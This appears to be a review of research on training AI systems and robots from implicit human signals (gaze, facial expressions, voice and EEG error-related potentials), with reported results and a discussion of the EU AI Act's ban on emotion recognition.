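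Some newer robots also learn to imitate human gaze. In *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), a virtual-reality headset records a person's gaze while they demonstrate a task, and the robot learns to predict both the gaze and the movements. It then processes the image in fine detail near the predicted gaze point and coarsely elsewhere, like a human retina. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) learns its gaze policy through reinforcement learning instead, without copying a person. The benefit of seeing the right place in sharp detail is therefore not evidence that human gaze contains feedback.

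### Evaluation: looking is not liking

Gaze can replace a rating only if it differs between outputs people like and outputs they don't. In each of 60 trials, Papadopoulos and colleagues showed 30 people a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side and asked which they preferred. People looked slightly longer at the image they chose (2.30 seconds) than at the other (2.13 seconds). A simple classifier used such differences to predict the choice correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

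The last place people looked predicted their choice better, at 76%. In the final second before pressing the key, people moved their gaze towards the image they were about to choose. This may reflect intention more than liking, and it comes just before the key press, which reveals the choice anyway.

Gaze was more useful for telling how sure people were. Unsure participants switched their gaze between the images more often, 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 for confident ones. The number of switches identified confident choices with 66% accuracy. Response time, the signal that drift-diffusion methods rely on, was 58% accurate, and always guessing "unsure" would have been right 55% of the time. A reward model could use the switches to give doubtful comparisons less weight.

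With text, the relationship between looking and liking was reversed. For the *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded 24 people as they read and judged pairs of chatbot answers. Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers. The effect was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer had the longer time per word in roughly 58% of pairs. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, so the study compares one group's reading with another group's preferences.

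The two findings need not conflict. A muddled 50-word answer read at 0.6 seconds a word takes 30 seconds, and a clear 80-word answer read at 0.5 seconds a word takes 40, so the reader spends longer on each word of the muddled answer but longer overall on the clear one. Before designers can treat longer looking as positive or negative feedback, they have to decide whether to measure time per word or total time, and establish whether the person is reading or looking at pictures.

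Drift caused more trouble with text than with images. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had readers look at a cross before each answer and shifted the recording to match. If a reader's gaze seemed to jump to another line while moving right, they moved the fixation back to the line the person had been reading. They still had to exclude two of their 26 participants.

### GazeReward

Collecting such recordings requires expensive equipment and raises privacy concerns, and nobody's gaze is available for the large preference datasets that already exist. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, avoided these problems by having software predict the gaze. Their method, GazeReward, adds the predictions to a reward model:

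1. An eye-tracking model receives the prompt and the answer. Its developers had trained it on recordings of people reading other texts, and its parameters stay fixed.
2. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model predicts up to five numbers: the length of the first fixation, the total reading time, the time before the eyes move on to the right, the number of fixations, and the proportion of readers who would look at the word at all.
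3. A small network converts these numbers into vectors of the same size as those the reward model uses for text.
4. The reward model receives the gaze vectors either in front of the text or added to the vectors of the matching tokens.
5. Training then adjusts the reward model in the usual way, so that it scores the preferred answer in each pair higher.

The table gives the percentage of unseen pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. Each row uses the best variant of GazeReward for that row.

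| Dataset | Base model | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report relative gains of over 10%. The rise from 54.7% to 62.3% is a relative gain of 13.9%, or 7.6 percentage points. The test sets were small, so the 4.3 points that Llama 3 8B Instruct gained on OASST1 amount to about 18 more correct pairs out of 416. But all 30 combinations of dataset, base model and gaze features did better than text alone, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

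None of this comes from the eyes of the people who judged the answers. The predicted gaze, $g$, is computed from the same text that the reward model already has, so for an ideal reward model it would change nothing:

$$P(\text{first} \mid \text{text}, g(\text{text})) = P(\text{first} \mid \text{text})$$

GazeReward uses the same predicted gaze for two raters even when they disagree about a pair, and its features do not reflect whether one of them skipped the second answer. Predicted gaze can still help an imperfect reward model, because the eye-tracking model has learned from data on human reading and may make properties of the text, such as its difficulty, easier to detect. But this is general knowledge about readers, not feedback from a particular person.

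It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on human reading. The main comparison is with a reward model that gets no extra input, so the gain could come from gaze information or just from having a few more numbers about each word. The OASST-ETC recordings add to the doubt. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran one of the eye-tracking models on the answers their participants had read, the predicted difference in reading time between preferred and rejected answers was only about 60% as large as in the real recordings. For answers on which the participants agreed, the difference was no longer significant.

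In a follow-up, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the predicted gaze more realistic. Readers of English take in about 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, but only 3 or 4 to the left. The team therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with the distance in each direction learned during training. Accuracy on OASST1 was 74.8%, up from 69.2% in their rerun of GazeReward, and the learned spread reached further to the right than to the left.

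The resemblance to human reading contributed little to that gain. A version that spread the time equally in both directions reached 74.2%, and the difference is well within the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread reached further to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the values smooths out errors in the predicted gaze, which would explain why it helps in either direction.

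Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, also used predicted gaze for credit assignment. RLHF normally gives a language model one reward for a whole answer, but they divided that reward among the tokens according to predicted gaze. Training converged in fewer steps, and final performance was the same or slightly better.

### Recorded gaze from chatbot users

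According to the review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), the first study to combine gaze with explicit feedback on language models used it to build a dataset for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* collected its data outside the laboratory. The 59 online workers in its dataset used their own webcams, and software recorded their gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while they questioned chatbots and compared the answers.

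The researchers trained reward models on different parts of this record, then used each model's predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. Another language model scored the small models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after the DPO training.

| Input to the reward model | Correct predictions of preference | Change in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55.5% | +0.12 |
| Gaze and answer length | 60.9% | +0.11 |
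| Mouse and answer length | 62.7% | +0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and answer length | 64.2% | +0.19 |

Real gaze contains some information about what people prefer, since it beat text alone. But it added only 1.5 points to what the mouse already provided, and including it nearly halved the improvement in the language models. The researchers suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam data. Gaze was most useful for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse. Long answers require scrolling, and the mouse then follows the eyes fairly closely.

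Webcams remove the cost of special equipment, but they add noise and create a new privacy problem. The researchers stored no video and worked with people who had consented. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's eyes or mouse movements without consent.

### Asking only when someone seems to disagree

A system could also use gaze to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. *Leveraging implicit gaze-based user feedback for interactive machine learning*, by Bhatti, Barz and Sonntag of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), proposes this because frequent questions annoy people and can lower their trust in a system. The proposed system would monitor the user's eyes and face, and would offer another answer or ask for a correction only when these suggest that the user disagrees.

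The proposal by Bhatti and colleagues describes a planned experiment and has no results yet. Participants would see images with labels, some of them wrong, and squeeze a hand-held trigger whenever they disagreed. The researchers chose a trigger because an earlier study of confusion had put its button on the screen, where it could attract the gaze that study was trying to measure.

They expect disagreement to show up as confusion or dissatisfaction, and cite a detector that recognised confusion from eye movements with 82% accuracy. Suppose a disagreement detector did equally well on right and wrong labels, and 10 labels in 100 were wrong. It would trigger about 8 questions about wrong labels and 16 about correct ones, so the user would answer 24 questions instead of 100, and the system would miss about two errors. Most of the questions would be unnecessary, but a misread glance would only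 lead to a question that takes a moment to answer, whereas in a reward model it would count as a judgement.

Another detector they cite reached 70% from gaze alone and 99% when it also used the users' demographic details. Bhatti and colleagues point out that such details can show which groups are confused more often, but not when a particular person is confused. They also expect individual differences in eye movements to limit how well their detector works on new people. Someone who calmly notices a wrong label may show no sign of it, and the system would then never ask. Asking a few questions at random moments would reveal how often that happens.

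## Faces, head movements and voices

Bhatti and colleagues propose watching a person's eyes and face only to decide when to ask a question. Other researchers have used facial reactions as the feedback itself, which requires a way to decide how much reward a smile or a frown stands for.

### Faces in place of buttons

The simplest way to turn facial expressions into feedback is to give each one a fixed number in advance. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 system by Joost Broekens that did this and added the number to the task's own reward. Nine stickers on the trainer's face helped the software recognise expressions. The robot learned significantly faster than one without this extra reward.

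A decade later, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, replaced the stickers with a neural network that classified expressions from a camera image, and used the result to train a car robot to find its way through a maze. Their agent keeps two estimates for each action. $\hat{Q}$ predicts the long-run reward from the task, and $\hat{H}$, as in TAMER, predicts the person's response. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

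$$\alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks towards zero with every step, so the person's face guides the agent's early exploration, while the task reward determines the agent's final behaviour.

This design tolerates a fair amount of misreading. If the classifier gets the sign of a reaction right with probability $c$, a reaction worth +1 enters the system as $2c - 1$ on average. At 80% accuracy, approval counts as +0.6 and disapproval as −0.6, so the better action still ranks higher. But if someone laughs whenever the car hits a wall, the classifier will count most of those collisions as successes, and the car will steer into walls until $\alpha_h$ has faded. Arakawa and colleagues ran their detailed comparisons with simulated observers that signalled whether the agent had moved closer to its goal, so those experiments provide little evidence about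 how people's faces behave.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) gave a button press a fixed value and let the agent learn how to interpret the user's face. The agent's task, inspired by prosthetic arms, was to choose the right grip for an object on a screen and then move forward to grasp it. When the agent did something unwanted, the user pushed the button, which gave it a 5-point penalty and sent it back to the start. A camera tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. From these facial points alone, without knowing the object or the current grip, the agent learned how much punishment to expect after each action. It learned to switch grips until the user looked approving, and only then move forward.

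In the hardest version, all 15 objects were new. The face-reading agent needed 137.4 button pushes on average, compared with 623.6 for an agent that learned from the button alone. The button-only agent had little chance of doing well because what it learned about one object did not apply to the next. But with only two grips to choose from, the button-only agent did better than the face-reading one.

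All of these results came from a single well-trained user, whom Veeriah and colleagues had told to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions. Expressions performed on instruction are explicit feedback. The experiment is good evidence that they can reduce the number of button pushes, but it did not test spontaneous expressions.

Li and colleagues compared performed and ordinary expressions at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 pressed keys to train a TAMER agent to play a Mario game. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train the agent. In fact only the key presses did, because software could not read faces accurately enough in a busy museum.

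Visitors who believed that their facial expressions counted as feedback exaggerated them. This made it easier for a model built on recordings of 498 people to predict from a face whether the person was pressing the positive or the negative key. Showing trainers how their agent compared with other people's had a similar effect. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted key presses alone.

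Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues reported in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (2016) that telling trainers to use their faces significantly worsened the agents trained by female visitors, especially girls under 13. The researchers had expected agents to do worse under this instruction, and had wanted to see how a second feedback channel would affect trainers' mental load.

In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used facial expressions to improve a program that draws sketches. They recorded how a small group of viewers reacted to its drawings, then trained a second network to steer it towards sketches likely to produce more positive expressions. In independent evaluations, people rated the new sketches more highly and reacted to them with more positive expressions. The meaning of an expression was again fixed in advance. This is easier to defend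 for drawings than for driving, because a drawing that makes people smile has arguably succeeded, while people watching a car may also smile when it hits something.

### Learning what a reaction means

Cui and colleagues wanted to use the reactions of people who were not trying to teach. Their method, EMPATHIC, has two stages:

1. People watch an agent perform a training task whose rewards the experimenters know. A neural network learns to predict those rewards from recordings of the observers.
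2. Somebody watches an agent perform a task whose rewards the agent does not know. The trained network, now a reaction mapping, converts that person's reactions into estimated rewards, and the agent learns from them.

The mapping's only input is the recording of the person, with no information about the task, so researchers can use it on a different task.

Cui and colleagues tied the observers' pay to the agent's score to give them a stake in its success. In the training task, Robotaxi, a bus drives around an 8 by 8 grid. It gets +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car, and the observer gained or lost the same number of dollars. The 17 observers, mostly computer science students, each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a bus for each of three sessions. They could choose their bus's appearance, which didn't affect its driving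 but might make them care about it more. The researchers made the bus keep switching between chasing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, partly to surprise the observers. Before the sessions, the observers learned only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

A program called OpenFace measured head position and the activity of individual facial muscles in each frame of video, at 30 frames a second. To capture nodding and head-shaking, the researchers subtracted the head's average position and measured how quickly the remaining movement went back and forth. They then merged neighbouring frames into longer chunks. Two of the researchers also marked seven gestures by hand: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. The network was trained to predict these marks as a side task, which was intended to help it learn from so little data.

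The hand-marked gestures tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some began early because an observer can often see a crash coming. An automatic search for the best settings produced a time window that started at the event and covered the next 12 chunks. The mapping therefore gives delayed estimates and misses a wince that ends before the crash.

For each event, the mapping gives a probability to each of the three rewards. The agent combines these probabilities over time using Bayes' rule, starting with equal belief in all six ways of assigning the rewards to the three kinds of object. Suppose the bus reaches a passenger, and the mapping gives probabilities of 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The agent's belief that passengers are worth +6 rises from one third to 0.5. After two more reactions with the same probabilities, it rises to 0.66 and then 0.78.

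### What the Robotaxi faces revealed

Before relying on a network, six of the researchers tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched one session from every observer next to a version of the game in which coloured shapes hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guessing.

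The six readers scored 0.21 on average, which means they put about 60% of the pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Individual scores ran from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the highest was significantly better than chance after correction for testing six readers. That reader's success suggests that the faces contained the information, but the other five could not reliably find it.

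The learned mapping also ranked the objects better than chance on one held-out session from each observer. The result was significant whether the network was trained with the hand-marked gestures (p = 0.0024) or without them (p = 0.0207). However, the network had trained on other sessions from the same 17 people. It mostly did badly on the observers the researchers had also found hard to read.

Cui and colleagues tried to predict several other quantities from faces, including the advantage, which a trainer's feedback represents in COACH. Each of these networks overfitted, and none did better than always guessing the average. This is possibly because the advantage can change at every step of the game while a face hardly changes from one step to the next, so nearly identical recordings had different labels. The mapping could thus detect crashes and pickups to some extent, but it got no usable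 information from faces about the turns in between.

A live test used ten new observers. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. These observers were not paid and had not practised driving the bus, so they had less stake in its score. In 9 of the 10 sessions, the bus still earned more than a bus that moved at random.

Random movement is a weak baseline because the bus drives competently towards whatever it rates as valuable. A stricter baseline is a bus that guesses which object is best, and it would choose passengers one time in three. The agent ultimately ranked passengers as most valuable in 7 of the 10 sessions, and guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. However, the agent's confidence in this ranking was high in only three sessions.

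For the transfer test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers adjusted the mapping to output only a score for how positive a reaction looked. They averaged the scores over each of eight arm movements and over everyone who had watched it, then used the averages to rank the movements. This ranking agreed fairly well with the true one ($\tau = 0.70$, p = 0.034).

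These samples suggest that untutored reactions contain some information about reward, and that some of it carries over to another task, but they are too small to establish how well the method works. Nine successes in ten sessions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The sorting result rests on eight movements and pools reactions from 14 people, which a robot with one owner could not do. The experiments also never tested the method on new people and a new task at the same time.

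### Smiles, individuals and distractions

In Robotaxi, frowns tracked bad events and nods tracked good ones, but smiles did not track either. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence against four earlier systems, which they say always treated a smile as positive. The criticism applies well to Arakawa and colleagues' fixed mapping but less well to face valuing, because a user who smiled in exasperation before each button push would have taught the agent to expect punishment after a smile.

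Smiles may be informative for each person in a group even if they are uninformative across the group. Suppose half the observers smile at 40% of pickups and 20% of crashes, because they are pleased. The other half smile at 20% of pickups and 40% of crashes, because they find crashes funny. Across the whole group, smiles follow 30% of both, so a mapping trained on everyone will learn to ignore them, though a mapping trained on one person could use them. The published Robotaxi results do not show whether this happened, but Cui and colleagues expect mappings fitted to particular users to work better.

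People also react to things other than the agent. The Robotaxi observers sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch, whereas someone cooking with a robot may frown at the food. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* that a person who shares a task with an agent may be reacting to their own mistake. They also cite evidence that people smile when robots make mistakes, and give fewer nonverbal signals to a robot when no other person is present.

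### Faces alongside explicit answers

Candon and colleagues at Yale University respond to these problems by using reactions to supplement explicit feedback. In the 2023 study, 194 people played two games of Space Invaders online while their webcams recorded them. In one game, a computer-controlled partner came over to help them while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it came only after it had finished. The late help was preferred by 60% of participants and the early help by 26%, while 14% had no preference.

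The researchers then trained four standard classifiers to predict each person's preference. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three answers. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases. A perfect score is 1, and guessing each answer as often as it occurs gives 0.33.

| Classifier | Survey answers only | With face and head movements | With game or personal details as well |
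|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Facial data helped three of the four classifiers, even though these players had not been told to be expressive. The gains are small, though, and the comparison favours the facial data because each score is the best from several versions of the input. The facial recordings came in four formats, each with five levels of compression, so models that used them had many more chances to score well by luck. The most useful inputs were still survey answers about whether players had liked the partner's behaviour and whether they had found it annoying.

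Reactions also change over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents recordings of 72 people playing Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and of 40 people having their picture taken by a robot. Total facial activity when the robot came over to help was lower in the last two games of Space Invaders than in the two before. This may be partly because the robot helped only once in those last games, at the end. But people also reacted more to its first visit in the third game than to its last visit in the fourth, although it used the same strategy both times.

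The photographer performed four actions before each of six photos, such as telling a joke or turning its head. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions but more expressive within each set of four. The overall trend was weak and left most of the variation unexplained. Even so, a mapping fitted to the first few minutes could misclassify familiarity as indifference. COACH addresses a similar problem for explicit feedback.

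Like Bhatti and colleagues, *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes that a robot ask a question when a person's reaction is ambiguous. The robot could also ask for help if it has tried several actions and the person's face has not changed. In an earlier experiment, people gave feedback sooner and more often if the robot reminded them before it changed its behaviour than if it reminded them afterwards.

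*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) gives an example in which both kinds of feedback are useful. A person making pizza with a robot likes to add the pepperoni before the cheese. When the robot hands over the cheese first, the mistake seems too small for the "bad job" button, but the person rolls their eyes and puts an ingredient aside. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kitchen that learns from buttons and from what people do with the ingredients, but not from facial reactions such as eye-rolls.

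The system assumes that the same preferences determine what the person does and what they want the robot to do. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to "pepperoni first" and "cheese first". Someone who wants pepperoni first will reach for the pepperoni 80% of the time, and someone who wants cheese first will reach for it 30% of the time. Seeing the person reach for the pepperoni raises the probability that they want it first to 73%. The robot later hands over cheese too early and the person presses "bad job", which is three times as likely if they want pepperoni first. This raises the probability to 89%, whereas neither signal alone would have raised it above 75%.

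The researchers tested the method on simulated people and 21 real ones. The errors in the table measure how far the robot's estimate was from the person's true preferences. The last column gives the share of the robot's actions that would have gone against those preferences.

| Source of feedback | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Unwanted actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
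| People's own actions | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

Combining button presses with the person's own actions clearly helped in simulation, where the simulated person pressed the correct button after every step. With real people, the differences in error were not significant (p = 0.07), and their actions did about as well without the buttons as with them. The clearer, though still tentative, pattern was that buttons alone did worst.

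Candon's dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), brings these studies together. The Yale experiments up to 2026 offer modest evidence that faces add information beyond survey answers, and that actions may add information beyond button presses. They have not yet tested a robot that learns from both faces and button presses while it works.

### Voices

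Voices have received less attention. Arakawa and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier studies of agents that learn from people, and only one, by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues in 2010, used voice. Candon and colleagues' 2024 recordings leave out tone of voice, and the dissertation lists spoken feedback among its open questions.

Speech can carry explicit and implicit feedback at once. If an owner says "lovely" in a flat voice as the robot drips water on the floor, a transcript would show praise, but the tone suggests the opposite. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* examined prosody, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, in two exploratory studies. It found that these features carry information about what is happening in a task, and recommends using them together with explicit feedback. A microphone can also pick up a reaction when the owner's face is turned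 away, but the sound alone doesn't show whether a groan was about the robot or something else.

### Consent and the law

Cui and colleagues list three ways EMPATHIC could do harm. Recording reactions without consent could help companies or political campaigns infer people's beliefs or make messages more persuasive. Faked reactions could mislead a robot, such as one trying to get through a crowded hospital corridor. A mapping may also misinterpret the reactions of people from groups that were rare in its training data. Cui and colleagues also warn against treating a mapping's output as a description of someone's character.

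Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban covers both selling such systems for this purpose and using them, and exempts only systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

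The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about the face and voice. Under European Commission guidelines from February 2025, the ban is also limited to biometric data, so it does not cover inferring a worker's mood from written messages. Detecting a smile or a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that detects drowsiness in drivers is allowed. The guidelines define the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and medical reasons do not include general monitoring of stress at work.

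A reaction mapping predicts reward, but a developer would probably struggle to argue that reward is not an emotion, because the Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, and Veeriah and colleagues describe face valuing as a mapping from facial expressions to user satisfaction. A factory robot that learned from a worker's frowns which tool to hand over next would probably be illegal, but one that stopped when the worker looked alarmed might qualify for the safety exception.

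The same restriction applies to schools. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. It estimated from their faces how positive and engaged they were, and used these estimates as a reward in choosing how to motivate each child. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but the ban would apply to a company that sold this tutor to European schools.

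The ban usually doesn't cover robots in private homes, or shops and call centres that analyse their customers' emotions. The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and generally requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. This duty is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' method, which hid from observers how their reactions would be used until the sessions were over. Li and colleagues' museum visitors exaggerated their expressions once they believed that an agent was learning from them. A household robot that must announce that it reads faces may get clearer signals from its owner, but more of those signals will be put on for the robot.

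## Brain signals that mark an error

An error-related potential is a change in the brain's electrical activity, measurable at the scalp, that follows a perceived error. It occurs when people notice their own mistakes or watch a machine make one, such as a household robot reaching for the wrong cup. People can fake a frown at the robot, but they have little control over what their brain does in the half second after the error. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that software can detect this signal after a single event.

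### From the scalp to a reward

Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect such a response because the voltages of many neurons add up when they receive input at the same moment. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* explains that EEG tracks brain activity to the millisecond but shows only roughly where it comes from. An error-related potential measures a few microvolts, so blinks, muscle activity and unrelated brain activity easily obscure it. Researchers reveal it by averaging many recordings. Averaging 100 of them cuts random noise to a tenth and leaves the response unchanged.

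In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) averaged brain recordings from people who watched a cursor or robot arm move towards a target. Compared with correct moves, wrong moves produced an upward peak about 300 milliseconds after the movement began and a downward peak at about 500, both strongest over the front and middle of the head. The exact timing varied with the task.

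A robot that learns from its latest action cannot wait for 100 repetitions, so it needs a classifier for single events. Each participant watched about 350 movements, 20% of them deliberately wrong, to provide data for calibrating the classifier. For each movement, the software took the signal from eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the movement began. It kept the few dozen measurements that best separated wrong movements from correct ones and fitted a linear boundary between the two. The device then started again with random movements and learned by Q-learning, with a reward of −1 for every action the classifier labelled an error and +1 for every other action. It had no other information about where the target was.

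Eye movements also produce voltages, so the classifier might have learned where people were looking. Iturrate and colleagues tested whether the same software could tell the direction of movement among moves that were all correct or all wrong, and it did no better than chance. The classifier could also have been responding to rarity, because any infrequent event provokes a brain response after about 300 milliseconds. But detection stayed equally accurate as the device progressed from random moves to mostly correct ones, so the classifier was probably not just detecting rare events.

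### Learning from a detector that is often wrong

If a robot makes a mistake in 10% of its actions, 1,000 actions include 100 mistakes and 900 correct actions. A detector that catches 75% of mistakes but also raises a false alarm after 20% of correct actions will raise 75 real alarms and 180 false ones, so only about 29% of its alarms are real. If the robot improves until it makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, that share falls to 7%.

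As with misread faces, the robot can still learn because correct actions receive higher rewards on average. With rewards of −1 and +1, correct actions average +0.6 and wrong ones −0.5. Repetition makes this difference clearer. If the same action in the same situation sets off the alarm both times it is tried, the probability that it is a mistake rises to 61%, and three alarms in three tries raise it to 85%.

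These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is only partly true. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), the detector recognised 77% of an agent's wrong moves in a maze, but only 72% of the cases where the agent wrongly stayed put. If people hardly react to some kind of mistake, the detector will keep missing it however often it happens.

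In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used software that checked two overlapping stretches of the recording from each event, a tenth of a second apart, for an error signal. The robot received a reward of 1 if neither stretch contained one, and 0 otherwise. Checking twice misses fewer mistakes but produces more false alarms. This suits their robot because a missed mistake reinforces the wrong action, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward.

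Another remedy is to weight each reading by the classifier's confidence. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the person perceived an error, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* sets the reward at

$$r = 0.5 - p$$

A confident detection ($p = 0.95$) then gives the agent a penalty of 0.45, and a doubtful one ($p = 0.55$) a penalty of only 0.05. The designer must still decide how much weight to give this reward relative to the task reward. A simulated robot arm succeeded in 22% of attempts with the task reward alone, in 37% when the brain signal had a weight of 0.3, and in 14% at a weight of 0.5. At 0.5 it also collided least, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the task. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by the same group, the best weight was 0.7, the highest tested, so the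 best weight may depend on the task.

Xu and colleagues put a learned reward model between the detector and the agent. Before training, each person watched 10 or 20 maze games while the detector labelled every move. The model treats the labels as coming from somebody who would choose move $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_h(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

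Here $Q_h$ is the long-run value that the person seems to place on a move, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly they prefer better moves. Training raises the probability of moves that drew no error signal and lowers the probability of those that did. A single false alarm among several clean readings therefore lowers a move's value but doesn't necessarily make it look like a mistake. As in DQN-TAMER, the weight of the human reward shrinks during training. The weight is $3e^{-n/80}$ in game $n$, so it falls from 3 to 1.1 after 80 games and to 0.15 after 240.

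### What the EEG experiments found

Most systems use an error-related potential to undo the mistake that caused it. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) point out in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* that fewer systems use it to prevent the next mistake. The table compares four systems that use it for prevention.

| Study | People | Brain signal | Detection | Learning |
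|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues | 12 | Live | 72.5–74.3% accuracy | About 12 targets reached in 100 actions, against 2 with random movement |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 with a simulated robot, 7 with a real one | Live | 91% and 90% balanced accuracy | 89% and 92% of the robot's actions correct |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | Recorded before the agent trained | AUC of 0.77–0.89 | 2.25 times as fast as without the signal |
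| *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* | 12 | Replayed from public recordings | Mostly 70–90% accuracy | 39% success, against 0% with a sparse reward and 54% with a detailed one |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on wrong actions and its accuracy on correct ones. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

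Iturrate and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a live brain signal alone can teach a device. The same classifier also worked for two target positions not used in calibration. The tasks were very small, though. The cursor had nine positions and the arm 13, and they moved one position at a time with pauses of roughly 2 to 4 seconds. By the end of a run, the cursor's routes were about 1.2 times as long as necessary and the arm's about twice as long.

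In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people controlled a robot arm with hand gestures, and the arm had to learn which of three movements each gesture called for. The arm's high success rate was partly due to earlier training on another person's gestures with simulated, error-free feedback. One participant also tried the task without this pretraining, and learning remained stable. Detection accuracy for the real robot is based on only four to seven mistakes per person. With four mistakes, missing one more lowers balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. For two of the seven people, the detector caught only about half of the mistakes.

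Xu and colleagues' method needed about 500 labelled moves per person, compared with about 2,070 for a version that collected a brain response at every training step. At one move every 1.5 seconds, that is 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. A detector calibrated on one game, in which a cart catches falling eggs, also worked on the maze, with an AUC of 0.81. Reusing a detector is helpful because calibration requires someone to know which actions are wrong, and there may not yet be anyone who knows that for a new task.

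They also argue that brain signals are more accurate than key presses. Online workers pressed keys to label moves in the maze, at the same pace as in the EEG experiment. After the researchers removed people who answered less than half the time, the remaining workers had labelled 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones accurately. With EEG recordings from 12 people, the figures were 70% for correct moves and 73% for wrong ones. EEG did much better on wrong moves, but this compares anonymous workers at home with volunteers in a laboratory. Many of the workers also said they needed more time per move.

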